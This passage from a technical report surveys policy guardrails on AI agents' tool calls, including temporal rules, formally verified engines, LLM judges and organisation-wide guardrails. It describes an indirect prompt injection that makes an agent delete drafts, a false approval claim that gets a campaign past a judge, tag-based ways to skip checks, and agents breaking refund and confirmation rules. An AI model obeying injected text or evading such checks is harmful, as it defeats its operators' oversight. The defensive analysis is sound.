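| Another 100 shares in A at 10:50 | Allow | The 10:00 approval still matches |
| 100 shares in A at 11:05 | Deny | The approval is more than an hour old |

The approver probably didn't intend to allow the second sale in company A. The policy only requires a matching approval to exist, and nothing marks the approval as used. A further condition that counts sales could prevent the second sale. AgentCore includes the current request in the count, so a limit of one sale means a count of at most one, not zero.

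Policies can also take trustworthy facts from the call history. The refund agent looks up order 4417 before it proposes a refund, and the log records the price that the lookup returned. A Dogwood policy could permit a full refund only if the amount equals the price from an earlier lookup of the same order. The policy would then use the price from the order system instead of one from the model, and would block the $600 refund.

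Calls that run at the same time are harder to handle. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 limit on total transfers sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the engine allows all three, $6,000 in total, because none has finished yet. If the policy is changed by one word so that it adds up requested transfers, the engine denies the third.

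An AgentCore engine can hold at most 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. The history covers only one session, which the calling program identifies with an ID sent with each request. A new session resets every count to zero. If the shop treated each chat as a session, a limit of three refunds a day would allow fifteen to a customer who opened five chats. Ray's daily cap on transfers to one recipient would fail in the same way, so a company that needs such a cap has to keep the total elsewhere, such as in the payment system. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the sessions in progress, and the agent has to obtain any approvals again. Operators can try a policy in log-only mode before they enforce it.

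The biggest drawback is that Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't work on temporal conditions. AWS built a separate language for these conditions partly so that ordinary Cedar policies would remain analysable. But the tools can't check rules about sequences, which are easier to get wrong, as the repeated share sale and the parallel transfers show. NVIDIA may face the same trade-off, since it wants both comparable policies and temporal ones.

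### LeanGuard

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine whose rules can refer to earlier events. The researchers wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the engine's verdicts always match the formal meaning of its rules. Lean checks the proofs once, when the researchers build the policy, so individual tool calls don't need a new proof.

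LeanGuard adds a third kind of rule to Cedar's two. A requirement is an obligation that must hold even when a permit matches, such as having the customer's confirmation. The verdict is

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (every relevant rule evaluates without error)

The last term covers missing information. Suppose a rule allows refunds on orders not marked as final sale, but an order's status is missing. An engine might treat the missing status as "not final sale" and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats it as an error and refuses the refund.

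The engine takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. Each confirmation applies to one exact call and works only once, which would prevent the repeated share sale. LeanGuard also records an approved call before the tool runs, so calls still in progress can count toward a limit.

The researchers tested it on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which agents help simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company while following each company's written policy. A language model drafted formal rules from those policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand, leaving 45 rules for 43 tools. The rules covered only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted the tasks without the guard, with a guard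 that only refused calls, and with a guard that also gave feedback. The feedback identified the broken rule and included a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

Across the two guarded conditions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. The researchers sorted them into five kinds of violation, and a call could count as more than one kind:

- **No authority (572 calls).** In 338 calls, the agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it used something that the customer didn't own.
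- **Invalid call (551).** Nearly all of these came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own phone.
- **Wrong order (411).** Most often, the agent acted before it had verified the customer's identity or read the record. Of these calls, 164 broke only the two rules that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's.
- **Prohibited action (313).** Most of these broke the airline's rules on cancellations, flight changes, bookings and compensation.
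- **Wrong state.** The call was well formed but didn't fit the current situation, such as cancelling a flight that had already left.

Many of these calls would have done no harm without a guard, since a telecom agent can't operate a tool it doesn't have. To measure actual violations, the researchers replayed the unguarded episodes through the formal rules and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something. These occurred in 28 episodes, about 2% of all unguarded episodes. The researchers also had a language model judge each episode against the benchmark's full written policy, and it flagged 9.7% of the unguarded episodes. The rate was about 15% for the two smallest agent models and 5% to 8% for the others.

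| | No guard | Guard, refusal only | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that ran against the formal rules | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes flagged by the judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later completed properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The zeros are true almost by definition, because a formal violation is a call that LeanGuard would refuse. The judge's figures are more informative because they also cover requirements that the researchers didn't formalise, and they show that the guard reduced the number of flagged episodes by a third or more. But the judge was the largest of the five models tested, so it also graded its own work, and it made mistakes. The researchers audited the 88 episodes that it still flagged under the guard with feedback. In 18 of them, the agent had correctly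 switched on roaming because the customer's line was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements outside the formal rules or came from errors in the simulated confirmation screen.

The guard that only refused calls lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, a statistically significant loss (p = 0.007). With feedback, the loss was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The difference between the two guards could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the evidence that feedback reduces the loss is weak. The evidence that it helps agents recover from individual refusals is stronger. Without feedback, they often tried the same call again.

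On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the guard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. Much of this reduction came from a very strict setup that let agents read records but not change them. Agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks with the guard, compared with 53.1% without it. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On these tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. The guard checks only tool calls, so it mostly missed attacks that make the agent's reply harmful. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it.

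LeanGuard can also look for a permitted version of a refused call. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, it found and proved an acceptable correction for 88, typically within 2 milliseconds. Of these corrections, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method. A rule author has to specify which edits preserve the customer's intention, or the guard could choose a permitted refund that the customer didn't request. LeanGuard ran this search on recorded refusals after the experiment, so no agent has yet worked with the corrections.

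### AgentSpec, Progent and Tether

Two earlier systems, AgentSpec and Progent, also check tool calls against explicit rules. According to Sankar and colleagues, each AgentSpec rule combines a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action, while Progent constrains tool calls to give an agent only the access its task requires (the principle of least privilege). LeanGuard mainly adds a proof that its verdicts match the meaning of its rules.

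All of these systems work best when a call's contents show what it will do. A refund call contains an order and an amount, but a coding agent may ask to run a script, and the command alone doesn't show which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system that runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. Tether monitors the requests the command makes to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. If the observed behaviour complies with the policy, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

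Tether also tracks sensitive data as it moves. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. A Cedar rule based only on the command would have the same result both times. Tether marks the inventory as sensitive at the start and passes that label on to any file that receives its contents, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. The label follows the data through any number of copies. With a log of events, as in Dogwood, the policy writer has to write a rule that traces the copies back, and that rule can cover only a fixed number of steps.

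This tracking is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if it didn't. This causes false blocks, at rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two collections of coding tasks. On the same collections, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, using one policy throughout and changing only the initial labels.

Tether can't follow data in detail through a database or a background process, although it can detect and block such interactions altogether. It also doesn't cover attacks that break no rule about where data may go. For example, an agent that writes a subtly wrong calculation into a program may touch only the files it is supposed to edit. To catch that, a guardrail has to assess what the change means.

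## Can a language model enforce policies written in plain language?

A language model can enforce many plain-language policies, but it sometimes misjudges a case and may give different verdicts on the same call. Companies use one anyway because some policies, such as "Do not share unreleased results", depend on what words mean. A fixed rule can check that an email goes to an address inside the company, but it can't tell whether the email contains unreleased results, which might appear as a spreadsheet, a single figure or a remark that the quarter went well. Blocking all outside email would enforce the policy, but it would also stop the agent from writing to suppliers.

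Rules about conversations cause the same difficulty. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) examines the airline policy from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that LeanGuard's developers also used. About two thirds of the policy's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer confirmed the booking. A fixed rule can check a confirmation that software has recorded, but a customer may confirm by writing "go on then". A guardrail needs a judge to interpret that reply. A judge is a language model asked to decide whether a message or tool call breaks a written policy.

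### Google's semantic governance policies

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* that Google launched a judge of this kind, called semantic governance policies, in preview on November 20, 2026. An administrator writes a rule in ordinary English and applies it to one tool or to all of an agent's tools. The judge works from that text without translating it into a formal language such as Cedar.

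Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that intercepts each response from the agent's model before the agent receives it. If the response proposes a tool call, the gateway sends the judge the call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge also reads the agent's system instructions.

It then checks the call against the company's rules and against what the user asked for, and the call has to pass both checks. The user-intent check is on by default and can deny a call even if the company has written no rules.

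If the engine rejects a call, it replaces the model's whole response with a denial message, so the call never runs. The agent receives a reason that it can pass on to the user. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* adds that a company can substitute its own message and the engine logs each verdict with the judge's rationale. In the document's sample log entry, approving one refund took 1,859 tokens, almost all of them input.

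### The finance agent

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's main example. A finance team's agent has tools to search and read shared files, email people and delete drafts. Its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority."

| Proposed call | Company rule | User's request | Verdict |
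|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Complies | Matches | Allow |
| Email the results to an outside investor, with a copy to the employee's personal Gmail | Breaks the rule | Matches | Deny |
| Delete the drafts in the Forecasts folder | No rule covers deletions | Doesn't match | Deny |

The employee asked for the first email, and the controller is allowed to have the results. The employee also asked for the second email, so only the company rule stops it. The judge denies the entire call, including the message to the investor, rather than removing only the Gmail address.

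The third call comes from an indirect prompt injection. The agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete the drafts. The employee never asked for that, so the intent check denies the call. If the company had turned this check off, the deletion would probably have gone ahead, because the only rule concerns results.

The intent check is easy here because the employee's request had nothing to do with deleting files. With a broader request, it is harder to tell which actions fall outside it. In another of Google's examples, a user tells an email agent to read new messages each morning and "process what you can." Forwarding all the user's mail to a stranger clearly falls outside that request, but paying an invoice that arrives by email might not.

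### What the judge doesn't see

Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that the judge's verdicts may vary because they come from a probabilistic model. Sehrawat recommends reviewing verdicts in log-only mode before enforcing them, and using the judge alongside other controls.

The judge also can't evaluate streamed responses. Google Cloud tells developers to turn streaming off for the agent's model, because a streamed call returns either an error or no verdict. The judge doesn't check replies that contain only text either, so it wouldn't detect the finance agent typing the results into a chat with the wrong person without calling a tool.

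Even for the calls it checks, the judge can use only the information it has been given. The finance rule applies until the earnings release, so Google advises putting the release date in the agent's system instructions. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the date, the judge may let the results out early.

A claim in the conversation can also be false. Google Cloud's *Best practices* gives the example of a marketing agent that may not start a campaign without explicit manager approval. The judge first denies a $50,000 campaign because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the judge allows it. Google presents this as the system working correctly, but a user could get the same result by lying. The company could close this gap by having the agent look up approvals in a system the user can't edit and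 rewriting the rule to require that lookup.

Enforcement also depends on how an administrator words the rule. Google's examples of bad rules include one against servers that are "too expensive" and one, with no time zone specified, against refunding "angry shoppers" outside business hours. Its good examples use the names of the tool's parameters and exact limits, such as a maximum of 72 hours for a test server or $50 for an account credit.

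This is sensible advice, but it weakens the case for using a judge. Cedar can enforce a 72-hour limit exactly, without using tokens, and gives the same result every time. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends such hard mechanisms whenever the policy's definition supports them. A judge is therefore best used for rules that are specific about what they forbid but depend on meaning, like the one on unreleased results.

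Google's three cases illustrate the design but don't measure how often it fails. According to Faisal, Google has promised to test the design on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents.

### Is it enough to tell the agent the policy?

The easiest way to apply a written policy is to put it in the agent's own prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* calls this a "Pretty Please" request because the model may ignore it. An outside judge is also a language model, so it may not enforce the policy any better.

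Kang and colleagues tested this on 50 airline tasks. Every agent had the policy in its prompt. Some also had checks in ordinary code, which had access to a tool call's arguments but not the conversation. Others had a judge that read the conversation and the policy before each tool call that would change something. A final version of the judge also had a checklist for each tool, written by a language model from the policy. The judge was always the same model as the agent, so any improvement came from the separate check rather than a more capable model.

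The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts.

| Agent | Policy in prompt | With code checks | With judge | With judge and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

The judge with a checklist did best for all three agents, but the gain was only three to six tasks per agent. The gains are statistically convincing when pooled but less so for individual agents. The code checks hurt two agents by blocking too many legitimate changes.

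Nearly all of the judge's benefit came from refusals. With the judge and checklist, all three agents were right every time on the 24 tasks where they should have refused. On the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 and Gemini succeeded no more often than before, and Claude's successes rose from 13 to 15.

The judge that had no checklist needed to see the conversation to know whether the customer had agreed. When the researchers hid the conversation from it, none of GPT 5.4's 104 attempts at tasks requiring a change succeeded.

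### AgentPolicyForge and PolicyGym

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, ran a larger comparison at AWS. AgentPolicyForge is a method for generating policy tests and training a guard on them, and PolicyGym is the dataset they made with it. Its scenarios are simulated applications, each with tools and a database that the researchers can reset. They built the test episodes as follows:

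1. They fill in one of ten rule templates. For example, "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes a $500 cap on transfers. Other templates cover prohibited hours, backdated entries and other people's records.
2. They specify a call that would break the rule, or one that would comply.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the specification into a user's request.
4. Claude Sonnet 5 acts as the agent. It sees the request but not the policy, and the application runs the calls that it proposes.
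5. A program checks the calls against the rule, and a language model labels them separately. A human reviewer then checks the model's label. The team discards any case that the program can't decide or the reviewer rejects.

This left 1,374 episodes, half of them threats (with at least one call that violates the policy) and half benign. In every threat episode, the agent breaks the policy with a tool it is allowed to use, so a guard can't succeed just by recognising forbidden tools. Of the episodes, 1,070 come from familiar domains (groups of scenarios that also supplied training data) and 304 from new ones. No test scenario appears in the training data.

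The guard is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Before a proposed call runs, the guard reads the call, the request, the policy, the tool's description and the visible state of the application. Over ten rounds of training, an attacker model wrote new requests, and the team fine-tuned the guard on equal numbers of violating and compliant calls, including some the guard had misjudged.

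Each cell in the table gives the rate for familiar domains, then for new ones. A threat episode counts as a failure if even one violating call runs before the guard blocks anything.

| Set-up | Threat episodes with a violation | Benign episodes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, not shown the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown the policy | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
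| Qwen3-14B as guard, untrained | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, trained | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% / 13.8% | 15.1% / 19.1% |

The "Pretty Please" prompt, which shows Claude the policy, removed about 85% of the violations. With the trained guard, violations got through in 44 of 535 threat episodes in familiar domains, compared with 79 for the agent shown the policy. The guard also rejected slightly fewer benign requests, 40 of 535 compared with 47. In new domains, where the samples are smaller, violations got through in 12 of 152 threat episodes with the guard and 20 for the agent shown the policy.

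The figure of over 98% is weak evidence of how often agents break policies in normal use, because the test included a threat episode only if Claude, unaware of the policy, had already made a violating call. An agent that doesn't know about a $500 cap will naturally make an $800 transfer when a user requests it.

The prompt and the guard also weren't tested under quite the same conditions. The guard judged a fixed list of calls from an agent that didn't know the policy, while an agent given the policy in its prompt could change its plans. The tests don't include an agent with both the policy and a guard, which a careful company would probably choose. They also don't measure whether the agent finishes the job after the guard allows a benign call.

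Much of the training's effect depends on which of the guard's labels stop a call. The guard can label a call as needing verification or as one to block, and in the main test only the second label stopped the call. Shang and colleagues also rescored the results as if both labels did. In familiar domains, the untrained guard then missed 3.2% of threats and the trained one 3.0%, a difference of one episode. The untrained guard rejected 14.6% of benign episodes and the trained one 12.5%. Training still helped, but mostly by making the guard block calls it would otherwise have labeled as needing verification. An operator who cares more about missed threats than delays could get much of the protection from the untrained model by blocking everything it flags.

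Half of the test episodes are threats. If only one in a hundred were a threat, and the trained guard kept its error rates on familiar domains, about 89% of the episodes it blocked would be legitimate.

The guard also did worse outside PolicyGym. In a pilot with 180 cases from a different simulator, training cut missed violations from 20% to 2.2% but raised false blocks from 34% to 48%. On VIOLA, a benchmark of agent teams, the guard missed 19% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 clean ones. A single false alarm flags a whole VIOLA run, and a run contains about 15 calls, which partly explains the high rate of false flags.

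PolicyGym's most important limitation is that all ten templates have exact conditions, because a program had to check the labels. If the right facts were available before the call, the same program could enforce these rules at runtime, but the researchers didn't compare their guard with that option. PolicyGym therefore measures how well a model applies rules about amounts, times and records, but not how well it recognises unreleased results.

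### Turning written policies into code

If code can enforce a rule, a language model can write the code instead of judging each call. In *GuardAgent* (2024), an early system of this kind, a second agent takes a written safety request, plans how to check it, generates the code and runs it on the first agent's actions. The system was over 98% accurate on a test of access to medical records and over 83% on a test of web agents. However, Kang and colleagues point out that the generated code can't read the conversation history, so it couldn't check whether a customer had confirmed a booking.

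*ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts rules from policy documents and groups them into "circuits", each covering a type of action. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant circuit and uses tools to check which of its conditions hold. This lets it consider a sequence of actions, but its developers tested it only on web tasks that didn't involve extended conversations with a user.

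Both systems still use a language model while the agent runs. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language policies into rules before the agent runs, as AWS does when it drafts Cedar policies from English. The finished rules return a verdict in microseconds without calling a model. They accept facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims.

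Code and a judge can also enforce a policy together. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines code that checks facts from the tools with a model that blocks calls above a chosen probability of violation. For the finance agent, code could check the date and recipients and allow any email that stays inside the company. The judge would then only have to decide whether outside email sent before the earnings release contained the results.

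## How does one policy cover all of an organisation's agents?

A company can cover all its agents with one policy by enforcing it in the platform they run on, where individual teams can't change it or forget to apply it. If each team sets up its own guardrail instead, the rules slowly diverge.

### How guardrails drift apart

Suppose a large retailer has 50 teams running agents, all starting in January with the same guardrail. In March the customer-service team weakens its violence filter because it keeps blocking angry complaints. In May the legal department asks every team to mask bank details in replies. Most do so within a week, but one team is busy moving its agent to another framework and never makes the change. Even if each team has a 95% chance of making the change correctly, the chance that all 50 do is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

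Controls are also scattered across prompts, code, gateways and frameworks, according to Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026). Two teams can therefore work from the same written policy while one enforces it at a gateway and the other only includes it in a prompt. The usual operational metrics won't reveal this difference, because an agent can complete every task and still break company policy, as Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* points out.

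One remedy is to share a policy file written in a common format, such as Microsoft's open Agent Control Specification. A security team can review the text once, and teams on different frameworks can load it. The wording is then the same everywhere, but each team still has to load the file and keep it up to date. Enforcing the policy in the platform removes that work, but covers only the agents that use the platform.

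### Amazon Bedrock, step by step

In April 2026, AWS made organisation-level guardrails generally available for Bedrock, its service for running models. Large customers often split their work among many AWS accounts, perhaps one per team, and arrange them in a tree. The root is at the top, with organisational units such as "retail" or "finance" below it and accounts inside the units. One account, the management account, administers the tree. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* describe the procedure:

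1. An administrator creates a guardrail in the management account and chooses its filters.
2. The administrator saves a numbered version, which member accounts can't modify. AWS doesn't accept a draft.
3. The administrator gives the member accounts permission to run the guardrail.
4. The administrator writes a short policy that specifies the region, the guardrail and its version, the models it applies to, and how much of each prompt to check.
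5. The administrator attaches the policy to the root, a unit or a single account. Everything below that point inherits it.
6. For each account, AWS merges the inherited policies with any attached directly to it. The result is the account's effective policy.

Bedrock then runs the guardrail on the prompt and response of every model call the policy covers. Developers in a member account can see which guardrail applies, but they don't have to configure anything. Because the policy refers to a fixed version, later edits to the guardrail have no effect until an administrator saves a new version and updates the policy. If the new version causes problems, the administrator can switch the policy back to the old one.

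This mechanism covers only model calls to Bedrock, so it doesn't apply to agents that use models hosted elsewhere. It also supports only five of Bedrock's six kinds of filter at this level, leaving out automated reasoning checks. The retailer could therefore use it to mask card numbers in every agent's replies, but would need a rule about tool calls, written in a common language such as Cedar, to stop an agent from refunding $600 on a $60 kettle.

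### When several rules apply

According to AWS's *Inheritance operators*, a lower policy in the tree can by default overwrite the settings it inherits. If the root's policy specifies guardrail A and the finance unit's policy assigns guardrail B to the same setting, finance accounts get only B, even if B is weaker. An administrator can prevent this by adding a lock to the root policy, written `@@none`, which no lower policy can reverse. The visual editor in AWS's console can't write the lock, so the administrator has to add it to the policy file by hand.

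Guardrails set outside the tree only add to the central one. An account's administrator can enforce a guardrail on all model calls from that account, and a developer can include another in an individual request. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that if central, account and request guardrails all exist, all three run, and the strictest setting applies where they set the same control differently.

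| Level | Violence filter | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Medium strength | Mask card numbers |
| Account (customer service) | Not set | Refuse investment advice |
| Application (refund agent) | Low strength | Block competitors' names |
| **What applies** | **Medium strength** | **All three** |

The agent's developers set the filter to low strength so that complaints like "Whoever packed this kettle should be shot" would get through. If the filter classifies that message as violent with medium confidence, the organisation's setting blocks it anyway. The developers can make the guardrail stricter for their own agent, but only a central administrator can relax the organisation's setting.

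### Settings that can go wrong

A mistyped guardrail identifier is the most disruptive documented error. AWS warns that an invalid identifier makes all Bedrock calls fail across the accounts that the policy targets. If the retailer attached such a policy to the root, all its agents that depend on Bedrock would stop working at once. The launch post also lists unenforced safeguards as a consequence, but no call can get through unchecked if they all fail.

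Other errors are harder to notice. An account's merged policy can be invalid, for example because it lacks a required setting. According to AWS's *About invalid effective policy alerts*, the account then keeps its last valid policy and receives no updates until somebody fixes the error. A warning appears in the console and in an activity log, though it may be delayed. If the security team had just tightened the policy, the account would keep using the weaker version while its agents appeared to work normally.

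Guardrails are also specific to a region, a geographical group of data centres. The administrator has to create one in each region and list every region in the policy. If the retailer has covered Virginia and Ireland and a team starts calling models in Tokyo, the organisation's guardrail won't check those calls. If the security team updates the guardrail in one region and forgets another, the copies will also end up with different rules, just as the teams' own guardrails did.

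One setting determines whether member accounts can limit what the guardrail checks. Applications can tag the parts of a prompt that need checking, which saves money when the rest is known to be safe. With the "comprehensive" setting, the guardrail ignores these tags and checks everything. With "selective", it follows them, so an application can keep most of a conversation from being checked by tagging only one harmless sentence. AWS recommends "comprehensive" unless the company trusts its developers to tag the right content.

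"Comprehensive" is the default, but administrators often start from a sample policy. The sample in AWS's documentation uses "selective" for system prompts, so the guardrail skips any system prompt without tags. During the preview, AWS also published a tutorial that advised administrators to ignore tags but included a sample policy that honoured them. An administrator who copied either sample unchanged would get weaker checks than the default.

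The list of models can also leave a gap. A policy can cover all models, only some, or all except a few, and a model on both the included and excluded lists is exempt. Some exclusions are necessary because, according to the preview tutorial, models without guardrail support, such as embedding models, return an error if a guardrail applies to them. However, excluding a model exempts it in every account the policy covers, so an exclusion meant for one team's experiment can also exempt other teams' agents when they use that model.

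Each centrally enforced guardrail also adds a charge. Its checks count toward the member account's usage limits rather than the management account's, so a busy team could hit its limit because of a guardrail it didn't choose.

### Microsoft Foundry Safety

In November 2026, Microsoft announced Foundry Safety, which brings together Foundry's safety tools. Developers configure guardrails, and a shared engine called agent controls runs them. The engine can apply fixed rules, classifiers and language-model judges, and Microsoft says it works across frameworks and clouds. Other tools test the controls by scoring the agent against a written specification or by attacking it.

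For rules that apply to many teams, Foundry uses Azure Policy, a general service for setting requirements on cloud resources. An administrator can apply a policy to a subscription, which typically covers a department or a large project, or to a resource group within it. The policies fall into five categories:

- **Models:** which models or publishers teams may use, and whether they may use preview versions.
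- **Agents:** which types of agent teams may create, and which software images those agents may run.
- **Tools:** approved tool types, connections and server addresses.
- **Network access:** which outside destinations agents may contact.
- **Safety controls:** required guardrails, such as filters for harmful content, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection.

A compliance dashboard with four views then shows administrators where the requirements aren't met. "Compliance" here mostly means following the company's own rules, which might not satisfy its legal duties.

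| View | What an administrator can find out |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which policies apply, and which agents or models violate them |
| Asset | Whether a particular agent, model deployment or set of tools complies, and what to change |
| Security posture | Which security recommendations need attention |
| Data security and governance | Which AI systems the company's data-protection tools cover, and what those tools have found |

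Bedrock adds the organisation's guardrail to each model call, whatever the team has configured, while Azure Policy mainly checks whether the team's configuration meets the organisation's requirements. For example, Microsoft explains that Azure Policy checks the types and addresses of configured tools, while separate controls in each project govern which tools a running agent can use.

This difference matters when a team's guardrail falls below the required minimum. Microsoft documentation from before the November launch describes an administrator finding a model deployment marked "Violations detected", comparing its guardrail with the minimum and choosing "Fix now". Until someone does that, the deployment can keep running below the minimum. A new or edited policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear in the portal or take effect, and results arrive only after a scan. The advantage is that an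 administrator can compare guardrails across a subscription and may discover, for instance, that the whole subscription has no content filter.

However, a correct configuration doesn't prove that a control works. *Five Questions, Five Drills* (Wiggers, 2026) describes tests for a small insurance-claims agent in Foundry. Each test reports a pass, a failure or a gap, and identifies who is responsible for enforcement. The idea came from practitioners who wanted to test guardrails when something goes wrong. One proposed revoking an agent's access while a second agent working for it still had a tool call waiting, then checking that the call did no damage.

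### The cost of stacking guardrails

If a message has to pass three guardrails, any one of them can stop it by mistake. Suppose each wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate messages, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. The combined false-block rate is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^3 = 5.9%

or almost three times the rate for one guardrail. In return, a violation now has to get past all three. If each misses 10% of violations, also independently, the combined miss rate is 0.1^3, or 0.1%.

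Real guardrails rarely make independent errors, because the same messages tend to be hard for all of them to classify. For example, 4% of legitimate messages might be hard to classify, such as jokes that mention murder. Each guardrail blocks half of these at random and no other legitimate messages, which still gives it a false-block rate of 2%. Among violations, 20% might be well disguised, and each guardrail misses half of these at random and catches all other violations. The three together then block 4% × (1 − 0.5^3) = 3.5% of legitimate messages and miss 20% × 0.5^3 = 2.5% of violations.

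The last column below assumes that one message in a hundred is a violation, as in the earlier example of 10,000 tool calls.

| Set-up | Legitimate messages blocked | Violations missed | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 2% | 10% | 69% |
| Three, independent errors | 5.9% | 0.1% | 85% |
| Three, partly shared errors | 3.5% | 2.5% | 78% |
| Three, identical errors | 2% | 10% | 69% |

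Shared errors reduce both the drawbacks and the benefits of stacking guardrails. With partly shared errors, 25 times as many violations get through as in the calculation that assumes independent errors. A company that multiplies its guardrails' miss rates will therefore usually underestimate how many violations get through.

Missed violations and false blocks can also overlap to different degrees. In the worst case, three guardrails miss the same violations but block different legitimate messages, so the company gets the full 5.9% false-block rate and no extra protection. Ideally, they would block the same legitimate messages and miss different violations.

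Bedrock's layers could make nearly identical errors or nearly independent ones. If the organisation, the account and the application all use the same violence filter at the same strength, the three copies will probably reach the same verdict on every message, so the extra copies would add charges without blocking more. AWS advertises in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) that the filters block up to 88% of harmful content. At that maximum rate, three identical copies would miss 12%, whereas three filters with independent errors would miss about 0.2%.

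When layers check for different violations, each adds false blocks but doesn't catch what the others miss. A filter for competitors' names won't catch a threat that the violence filter has missed, so the miss rate for threats stays at 10%. Stacking reduces misses only when two guardrails check for the same violation in different ways, such as a classifier and a judge. Even then, they may share a weakness, such as the sensitivity to jailbreak-like wording that Waibl and colleagues found in many specialised detectors.

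A company can measure how much its guardrails' errors overlap by running them on the same labelled sample of messages and counting how often they misjudge the same message. It can't calculate this from the error rates that vendors publish for each guardrail.

### A common baseline and who can make exceptions

AWS suggests a baseline for the whole organisation, further controls for each department, and safeguards specific to each application. This works best if the baseline is short. Every false block in it affects every agent, and no team can remove it. Masking card numbers is a plausible candidate, although a fraud team might need to see them. A strict violence filter is a poor one, because an agent that sorts customer complaints or moderates reviews has to read violent language. (Uber goes further in sharing and uses one guardrail model for many agents.)

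Some team will eventually need an exception to the baseline. In AWS, only the management account or a delegated administrator can change the central policy. They can attach a different policy to the team's account unless a lock higher up prevents it. Foundry lets the author of a guardrail policy exempt individual deployments or resource groups, and Microsoft suggests this for test environments and older deployments that can't meet new requirements.

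Anyone with the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role for the subscription or resource group can create or edit those policies. A company that makes team leaders Owners of their own subscriptions may therefore be letting them grant their own exceptions. It would be safer for the team to request an exception and for someone outside the team to approve it, with an end date. Without an end date, an agent exempted for a month of repairs may still be exempt years later.

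Exceptions can also be too narrow or too broad. Exempting the complaints agent from the violence filter is reasonable, but moving its whole account to a weaker policy might also leave a refunds agent in that account with less protection. Companies that put unrelated agents in the same account will find it harder to make an exception for just one.

### One mistake, every agent

A shared policy concentrates risk, because an error in it affects every team. Suppose any guardrail, local or central, has a 2% chance of containing a serious error in a given year. If each of the retailer's 50 teams has its own guardrail, the chance that at least one is faulty is 64%, and the expected number of affected teams is one a year. A single central guardrail has only a 2% chance of a serious error, but the error would affect all 50 teams, so the expected number is still one. Central control reduces that number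 only if the central guardrail is less likely to contain an error than a local one, which is plausible because a company can review one policy far more carefully than 50.

The worst outcome is still more severe with a shared policy. If one team's agent fails, the retailer can send customers to another channel, but the other channels may fail too if a mistyped identifier makes all the agents fail together. An attacker who finds a gap in a shared guardrail can also try it against every agent in the company.

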